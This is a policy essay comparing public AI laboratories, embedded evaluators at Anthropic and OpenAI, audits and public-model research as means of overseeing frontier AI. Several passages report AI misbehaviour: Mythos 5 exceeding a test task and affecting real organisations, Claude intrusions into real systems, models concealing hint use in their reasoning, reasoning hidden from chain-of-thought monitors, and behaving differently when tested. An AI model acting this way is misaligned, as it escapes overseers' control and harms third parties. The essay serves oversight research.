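Britain's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 supports the premise about enforcement, because belonging to a joint laboratory would not have given the AI Security Institute a right to test the model.

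Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that legal powers are not enough. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where its scientists analyse the samples that inspectors bring back, so it does not have to rely on the inspected state for the results. AI inspectors who could enter a company's offices but had no chips, tests or engineers of their own would have to run their checks on the company's machines with the company's help. Many of the tests they would need do not exist yet and would take research to develop.

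If catastrophe is as close as the critics fear, a treaty could also come too late. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the kind of inspection agency they admire, took more than a decade to negotiate and came into force only in 1997. The critics answer that governments can agree on limits before working out the details, as the EU did when it passed the AI Act without defining every technical threshold. They recommend that the world do the same and create the institution after the agreement. Their main example, the IAEA, does not fit this order. It began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its present job, opened for signature only in 1968.

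It is hard to tell whether one project draws support away from the other. The companies paying for EFAI would probably not spend the same €800 million on inspectors. However, ministers have limited time and would much rather announce a new laboratory than a ban. The two ideas are at least compatible, since Hassabis wants both, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called for an international body modelled on the IAEA.

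An inspection agency would need a laboratory where it could run other developers' models and examine their inner workings, which is different from the one Europe is building. If the agency trained frontier models of its own, it would be inspecting its competitors. The scientists at Seibersdorf, similarly, analyse nuclear material but do not build reactors. Examining models requires far fewer chips than training one from scratch, but the developers would have to hand their models over.

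## Fourth view: secure access to private models instead

Some people who want stronger oversight would put most of their effort into securing access to private models. With access, governments and outside groups can examine these models without waiting for a treaty or building a laboratory. Supporters of this view argue that the serious risks lie in the models companies train and use, so a public model is at best a stand-in for them. They conclude that overseers need rights to examine private models, and good terms for using them as tools, more than they need models of their own.

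Some of the danger also comes from how a company uses its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a group that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why examining a finished model just before release misses too much. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. An examiner can't learn how Anthropic monitors its own agents by studying Apertus, however thoroughly.

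### What a full audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, should do most of this work. Miles Brundage, the lead author, proposed a joint civilian AI project in 2024. The other contributors include Dean Ball, who argued for public computing, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing.

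Proponents define an audit as outsiders using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. They might see the model's internals, training records and governance papers, and interview staff.

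The proposal grades audits by how much they can establish, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AAL). AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best anyone was doing in January 2026. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's word and assesses risk across the organisation. At AAL-4, the top of the scale, verification is continuous and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

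The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. This is a large concession, because a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed. For now, a regulator could use audits to catch mistakes and weak reasoning, but should be much more careful about treating them as proof that a company is honest.

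The proposal would also protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. The public might get only a redacted report, but the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full one.

### METR inside Anthropic

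In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

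METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's work from outside. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) examined that argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how its staff used the model. More seriously, METR thought the survey was weak evidence. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

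METR's next major review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples in it that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

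That finding is probably the best evidence for this view, because nobody could have reached it by studying a public model or even by reading what Anthropic had published. But the review was fairly light. It was based only on the risk report, and the reviewers did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the conclusions did not change when Anthropic checked the text, but readers have to trust METR about examples they cannot see.

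They had to trust METR even more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what was missing. METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

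Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November subject, the speed at which AI is improving itself, was more commercially sensitive, but it is also something a regulator would particularly want to know.

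Preparing for an audit can uncover problems that a company has overlooked. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude broke into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this batch contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

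### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in models' internals. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

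*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, sets out the terms for six weeks of work on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each team member. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace.

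Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. However, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, this rule hides some of the most important findings from the public and from any regulator that relies on the published report.

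Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo has the right to speak publicly about the limits on its work, and has done so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots.

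*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might no longer be able to reach a definite finding.

In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

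### Public evaluators and their powers

Developers give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) its access voluntarily, and that access can be deep. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet, as was its practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on 4 August, and Anthropic's study of what went wrong followed in October.

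The British government funds AISI and has promised it priority on public supercomputers. These supercomputers can host a simulated network or analyse the results, but a closed model normally runs on servers that its developer controls. Even a well-funded public institute therefore tends to depend on the developer for both permission to use the model and the computing that runs it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that it concentrates on national security at the expense of matters such as privacy. The companies supply the access and at least some of the computing, since Anthropic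 has promised its government evaluators an allocation of computing. But CAISI may have more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests, because its parent department had Fable 5 taken offline within days in June, and a company would have to consider that before refusing to cooperate.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the legal right to evaluate models. Its AI Office can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it is following the rules, or to investigate a large-scale risk. The office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

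The law therefore provides access to the models, but it does not specify who provides the computing. If the office tests a model through an API, the model runs on the developer's machines. If it obtained the weights, it would need large machines of its own or time on a public supercomputer. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. ENISA's months of talks over Mythos 5 suggest that EU bodies may try to negotiate access before they compel it.

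### A sandbox for judges

Courts mostly need AI as a tool, so they can largely get access by buying it. Ho and Martin argue that judges need somewhere safe to try the leading models before relying on them in live cases. Practice among federal judges is unsettled. In the survey, a fifth prohibited AI in their chambers, 18 percent discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

Ho and Martin tested Claude Fable 5 on a task that a court might face in a challenge to a government decision. They asked it whether an agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of some environmental rules. In 18 minutes the model searched a file of 88,800 public comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with citations. The memo was a useful start, but the record of the model's steps showed that it had opened only the top ten results of each search. A judge who saw only the polished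 memo would not have known how much the model might have missed.

They consider and reject four other policies:

- A ban would leave judges knowing less about AI than the lawyers who appear before them, and would not stop a curious clerk from using a personal phone.
- Leaving each judge to choose a product would make confidentiality depend on account settings that the judge might misunderstand.
- Relying only on established legal publishers would mean weaker tools. In a comparison of ten states' laws on open meetings, Westlaw's tool analysed a Pennsylvania law on municipal pensions by mistake, and Fable 5 gave clearly better answers for at least seven of the states.
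- Running their own model, as South Korea's Supreme Court plans to, is in Ho and Martin's view beyond American courts.

In the sandbox they prefer, the courts would control the interface, log-ins and records, while the models stayed on their developers' servers. A judge could ask several models the same question, compare their sources and intermediate steps, and record which version gave each answer. The contracts would limit training and data retention. The companies would also have to report security incidents, refrain from building profiles of judges and restrict which of their staff could read prompts.

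Stanford already runs something similar for nearly 40,000 students and staff. It lightly adapted free software called LibreChat and launched the service without a dedicated AI team. One or two full-time engineers and a part-time employee now run it, with some help from contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, or less than $2.50 per person. Serving judges might cost more, because long research tasks use far more computing than short chats, but it would still cost a tiny fraction of what training a public model would.

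This proposal's great strength is its low price, and a court could have a sandbox running within months. But Ho and Martin suggest limiting the sandbox to public records at first, so at that stage it would help judges learn about AI but not help them with confidential evidence.

### Access on the developer's terms

One objection is that overseers are not independent if the developer sets the terms of their access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

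Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team moved in. In its reports since then, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence, its monitoring and its estimate of its own progress. But the point about revocation still holds, because Britain's AISI had no recourse over Mythos 5.1, and METR would have none if Anthropic ended their arrangement.

Dependence can also affect which questions outsiders ask. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, and that academics who rely on corporate partnerships for computing may let those partnerships influence what they study. This is harder to detect than a redaction because there is no public record of the studies researchers decided not to propose. Hatheway wants a network of independent institutes with their own computing and stable funding from governments and philanthropists, which would combine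 secure access to private models with public computing for researchers.

Supporters of access can reply that the law could set the terms instead. A statute could require developers to admit evaluators, forbid retaliation against critical ones and let someone other than the developer decide on redactions. EU law already does some of this. In the United States, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI be required to evaluate powerful models before release. A few days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed evaluation.

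The value of such a law depends on its details. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that the plan would not let CAISI stop a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then have a duty to test models but no real power over their release. Khan also notes that companies would decide what to leave out of their public safety reports, under exceptions "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan proposes that an adjudicator settle disputed redactions and that companies file the full reports confidentially with a regulator. That would have helped in November, when METR based its conclusions on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

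National law also applies only within a country's borders. Britain could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model there, but it could not have overruled the White House's request in September to withhold new models from the institute.

### When the state has to do the work itself

If the law requires audits, somebody has to decide whether officials or private firms carry them out. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for guidance in nine existing auditing systems, examining who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The systems cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

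Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were poorly understood, and failures could badly hurt outsiders. The same was true where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

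Frontier AI meets all these conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could handle the more routine work, such as audits of a company's governance or security and tests that need only a model's answers.

The study describes who conducts audits in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work, so it cannot show that public auditors catch more problems. It assumes that a system works best when the auditor suits the risks. The sample is also small and mostly American.

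Its advice nevertheless conflicts with current practice. METR's work inside Anthropic involves sensitive information, poorly understood risks and few comparable companies, and Stein and colleagues would give that kind of work at least partly to the state. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they do not want to depend entirely on governments to have the necessary skill and speed. That worry is reasonable, but Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, which is few enough for a government to assess directly. With so few potential clients, a private auditor who offended one could lose a large share of its possible work.

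Doing the job publicly would take far more people than the six METR has at Anthropic. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff, as they do for nuclear safety and the life sciences. They suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors with public money and industry fees, so auditors would not have to negotiate payment with each company they examine.

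## What a public model can reveal about a private one

People who favour access to private models regard a public model as a stand-in at best. Its usefulness in that role depends on what the overseer wants to know.

An overseer may want to know how a type of model behaves, for example whether chatbots in general can recite books from their training data. A fully open model is often the best one to study, because researchers can change one factor, retrain the model and see what happens.

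An overseer may instead need to know what a particular company's model does. If a patient sues OpenAI because ChatGPT recommended a dangerous dose, studying Apertus cannot establish what ChatGPT tells patients. The court's expert could use Apertus only to design and rehearse a test of ChatGPT.

A public model can seldom show what a company did in training, such as which data it removed or which answers it rewarded. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes an exception. Models tend to memorise the text they were trained on most recently a little better than earlier text, and the makers of Pythia, a fully open model family, published the order of its training data. An examiner can measure the probability a suspect model assigns to passages from that data and check whether the probabilities follow Pythia's order. If they do, somebody probably built the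 suspect model from Pythia. The signal was much clearer for a version with 6.9 billion weights than for smaller ones, which memorise less. The method could catch a company that had secretly built its product on a public model, but it cannot show how a company trained a model from scratch.

### The inference from public to private

For most other purposes, an overseer has to infer a private model's properties from those of a public model. If the private model resembles the public one in the ways that produce a property, it probably has that property too. The overseer must assume that the two are similar enough in architecture, data, scale and later training.

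Architecture is the easiest of these to check when developers publish it. Prelude closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3, so a finding about one has a good chance of applying to the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be different. It is reportedly a "looped transformer", which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so has more room to reason before it writes anything (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers have said Astra reasons less in visible text. If an overseer found that OLMo had to write out its steps to solve hard problems, it would be risky to assume the same of Astra.

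A finding about one model may not apply to another with the same design if the two were trained on different data. The Apertus team kept its training data free of text from websites that refuse AI crawlers. If Apertus cannot reproduce a newspaper's articles, that is no evidence about whether a model from a company that licensed the newspaper's whole archive could reproduce them.

Scale matters because some abilities appear only in larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how OLMo-2 learns to use labelled examples in a prompt, running 30 prompts of each type on six saved versions of the 1-billion-weight model and five of the 7-billion-weight one. These versions covered training from about 20 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Both models could copy a repeated label from the start. By 630 billion tokens, the larger model could also retrieve the right label 67 percent of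 the time when each label appeared only once. The smaller one never learned to do this. Someone who tested only the smaller model could easily have concluded that OLMo-2 lacked the ability.

That experiment compares two public models, and outsiders cannot repeat it on Claude or GPT-6 because they do not have the versions of those models saved during training. The jump in size from 7 billion weights to a frontier model is also far larger than the jump that changed the result.

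### How later training changes a model's honesty

Assumptions about later training are perhaps the hardest to check. Tan and colleagues note that companies often keep their post-training data and design choices private even when they publish a model's weights.

In *where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot used four public versions of OLMo-3 to see how much these choices matter. The first had only pretraining. The second had also learned from sample answers, the third from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the fourth from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

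Dhoot chose 100 exam questions that the pretrained model answered correctly at least twice in four attempts, then planted a wrong answer as a hint in the data accompanying each question. Each version of the model attempted every question 20 times. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether that version had followed the hint and whether its written reasoning mentioned doing so.

The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. Training on sample answers nearly doubled that rate, but the model then concealed the hint's influence in only 43 percent of the cases where it followed the hint, the lowest share of any stage. After training on comparisons, that share rose above 50 percent. In many of these cases, the model altered its arithmetic or reinterpreted the question until the planted answer seemed correct. Reinforcement learning made the model least likely to follow the hint,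 but no less likely to conceal the hint's influence when it did.

The pretrained model had the highest concealment rate, mostly because it often rambled for pages without mentioning the hint or gave its answer before its reasoning. A researcher who looked only at the score could have mistaken this bad formatting for deception.

A smaller test on 60 questions from another exam showed broadly the same pattern. Dhoot did not check the effect of each stage on a frontier model, and outsiders could not do so without a company's help. In an earlier experiment, Dhoot compared 11 finished models and found that they readily followed simple hints but had to write out their reasoning when a hint required calculation. Outsiders can often confirm that finished models share a behaviour, even when they cannot confirm that the same training caused it.

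### Gaps in the public record

Even a fully open model does not always give researchers what they need. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found common patterns of memorisation across fully open models of different sizes and families, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to generalise. But the researchers left out Apertus 70B because its makers had published scripts for collecting the pretraining data rather than the data. Running the scripts would have taken a lot of computing and might have produced a different dataset, since web pages change and disappear. The researchers also could not include open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek or Llama.

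Xu and colleagues list the exact versions of the datasets they used for Apertus 1.5, all of which are open for download. This should make such studies easier.

A published history can also have gaps or branches. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed three sizes of OLMo 2 from pretraining to the finished chatbot. The developers had made the two larger models by merging several parallel training runs, so the researchers had to choose one run to represent each. Their record of how bias developed in these models therefore differs slightly from the history of the models people use.

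### Do neurons work alike in different models?

Some researchers hope to examine models by reading their internal calculations. The smallest convenient units are neurons, each producing one number that affects later calculations. Most researchers have believed that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so they train a second model to separate the concepts.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of the model's neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He reported similar results in models with trillions of weights, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, but called the whole account a working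 hypothesis and warned that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Anthropic published a related result the next month. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The two results support similar conclusions but measure different things. Cammarata counted the jobs a neuron has across everything it responds to, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds on a single occasion. In one of their examples, a neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the last of the four Gospels. A neuron that did one job in recipes and an unrelated one in legal documents could pass their test every time and still count against Cammarata's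 90 percent. Their result therefore makes Cammarata's view more plausible but does not confirm the figure.

It is also weak evidence about Claude. The "John" neuron belongs to Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the study's summary gives no result for any Claude model. Anthropic's researchers could in principle have checked Claude, but their published results mainly show that similar findings hold in another open model. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson), also from Anthropic, still described neurons as contributing to several features at once.

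Larger models are also harder to examine. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one Qwen model's specialised sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same error limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In OLMo, the number rose from 45,000 to 105,000. If the trend continues, an examiner would have far more to read in a frontier model, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

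Some experts doubt that the new work changes much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

An informal project worked in the other direction, testing whether a finding about private models also applied to public ones. Anthropic had reported that the middle layers of its closed models contain internal directions that steer their output. For *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run similar measurements on open models. The agent found a comparable division into layers, but different models compared at matching depths had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical and near 0 means unrelated. Elie is not a specialist and described the experiments as "vibe coded", so the numbers need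 checking. They would be consistent with models sharing a general layout but differing a good deal in detail.

Most of these studies needed only weights that private companies had already published. A fully open model also provides versions saved during training, which an examiner needs to trace how a neuron develops. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

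### Could outsiders have found the problem with visible reasoning?

Many AI models write out a "chain of thought" before answering, and overseers can read it for signs of deception or harmful plans. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how different stages of development affect this safeguard.

The researchers used two indirect measures. One was how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, since an overseer cannot read steps the model never writes. The other was how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, since a model with more control might hide something.

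Researchers found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, were also better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

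Outsiders could have done much of this with public models. They can calculate the perplexity of any open-weight model, compare OLMo's training stages as Dhoot did, and train small models with different architectures. They could also have used OpenAI's own monitorability tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets, with code for scoring the results, in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). An independent group with enough computing power could probably have discovered the general relationship before OpenAI published it.

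It would have been harder to show that the relationship held for frontier models. Outsiders can test what those models do without visible reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task the models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. But outsiders also need each model's perplexity before post-training, which companies had usually kept secret.

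OpenAI released its figures by the end of November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing them "took some consideration" because they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic has since published its own figures, and draganover wants every frontier developer to report how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its models.

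Even with those figures, results from public models may not carry over to private ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models still improve when perplexity is held fixed, at about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall, and that this improvement comes mainly from better post-training. Ivanov was unsure whether closed frontier models would follow the same trend.

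Later reports from developers fit OpenAI's prediction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers could have learned from public models to look for this change, but not how far it had gone at either company. Disclosure is still incomplete, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omitted at least one of the four indicators it proposed for developers to report.

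### An example: a disputed data filter

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its model cannot help people break into computer networks, because the company removed all text about hacking from the training data. The regulator doubts this and asks a public laboratory to test the claim with a replica. The laboratory could proceed as follows:

1. Take the published training data of a fully open model, and build a filter that follows the company's description.
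2. Train two models that are identical except that one learns from the filtered data and the other from all of it.
3. Give both models the same hacking tasks in a closed test network.
4. Train both further on a small, fixed amount of hacking text, and measure how quickly each improves.

Training two models the size of Prelude at the efficiency the Apertus team achieved would take about a million GPU hours, roughly what Voltage Park gave NAIRR. Training two models with 1 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens each would take only about 40,000 GPU hours. But a small model might be unable to hack even when trained on unfiltered data, just as the small OLMo-2 never learned to retrieve labels. In that case, comparing the two models would not show the filter's effect.

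If the filtered model could still hack, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the company's explanation, and the laboratory could search the data for what the filter had missed. If the filtered model could not hack but its unfiltered twin could, the regulator would know that this kind of filter can work, at least in models of that size. The laboratory could also measure what other abilities the filtered model had lost, such as finding and repairing security flaws.

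The fourth step helps separate missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. A model can fail a test and still contain the relevant facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied methods that try to make an open-weight model forget hazardous material after training, including material on cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Filtering may work better because it happens before training. A replica would give researchers a model that had never seen the removed text, which they could compare with one that had only learned to suppress the knowledge.

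Public models can also help the regulator judge how much a few missed documents matter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added a small number of artificial examples to Apertus's training data so that researchers could study data poisoning, in which someone plants text to change a model's behaviour. They published the examples, so outsiders can look for their effects in the finished model.

However, a replica cannot show that the company used the filter it described, or used it on all its data. The company might have removed hacking manuals from the web pages in its training data and then trained the model on conversations written by another model that had been trained on them. A model much larger than the replica might also work out how to attack a network from ordinary programming text that the filter was right to keep. The regulator would need the company's training records to check the first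 possibility, and tests of the company's model, preferably without its usual refusals, to check the second. Embedded evaluators might see this evidence, or the regulator might have to demand it by law.

The replica would still help the regulator decide what to ask for. The regulator could require the company to repeat the fourth step on its own model, under supervision and with the same hacking text. If that model learned as quickly as the unfiltered replica, the company would need to explain why. But a frontier model may learn new skills faster than a small one regardless of its training data, so a fair test would also need a model of similar size that the company had trained without the filter.

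## Whether public models are good enough for oversight work

An overseer who wants to translate evidence or search a company's files needs only a model that does the work well, even if it doesn't resemble Claude. People who favour access to private models doubt that public ones can do such work well. Whether they can depends on the task as well as on the size of the capability gap between public and private models.

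### Training compute compared

Companies keep many details of their models secret, so analysts often start with training compute. For a standard language model they estimate it as:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the software multiplies and adds once per weight to make its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For the two main public models in Europe, this gives:

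- **Apertus 70B, version 1.5:** 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **Prelude 9B:** 6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula is slightly low for Apertus. It gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for version 1.0, about 7 percent below the team's own count.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A Claude model at that limit would have used 14 times as much compute as Apertus and about 180 times as much as Prelude.

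The real ratio could be smaller or larger. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But "most" allows exceptions, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that these exceptions could include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models.

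Governments could afford to close a fourteenfold gap. The computing time promised to the European Future AI Initiative for one year would be enough to train a model with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Why compute is a poor guide to the gap

The ratio probably understates how far Apertus trails on difficult work, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and believes that his company trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He has a commercial reason to say so, but he also said that Anthropic now wants regulators to lower the compute threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

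Training after pretraining also matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Apertus 1.0 had no reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method known to help with mathematics and code. The team added it in version 1.5.

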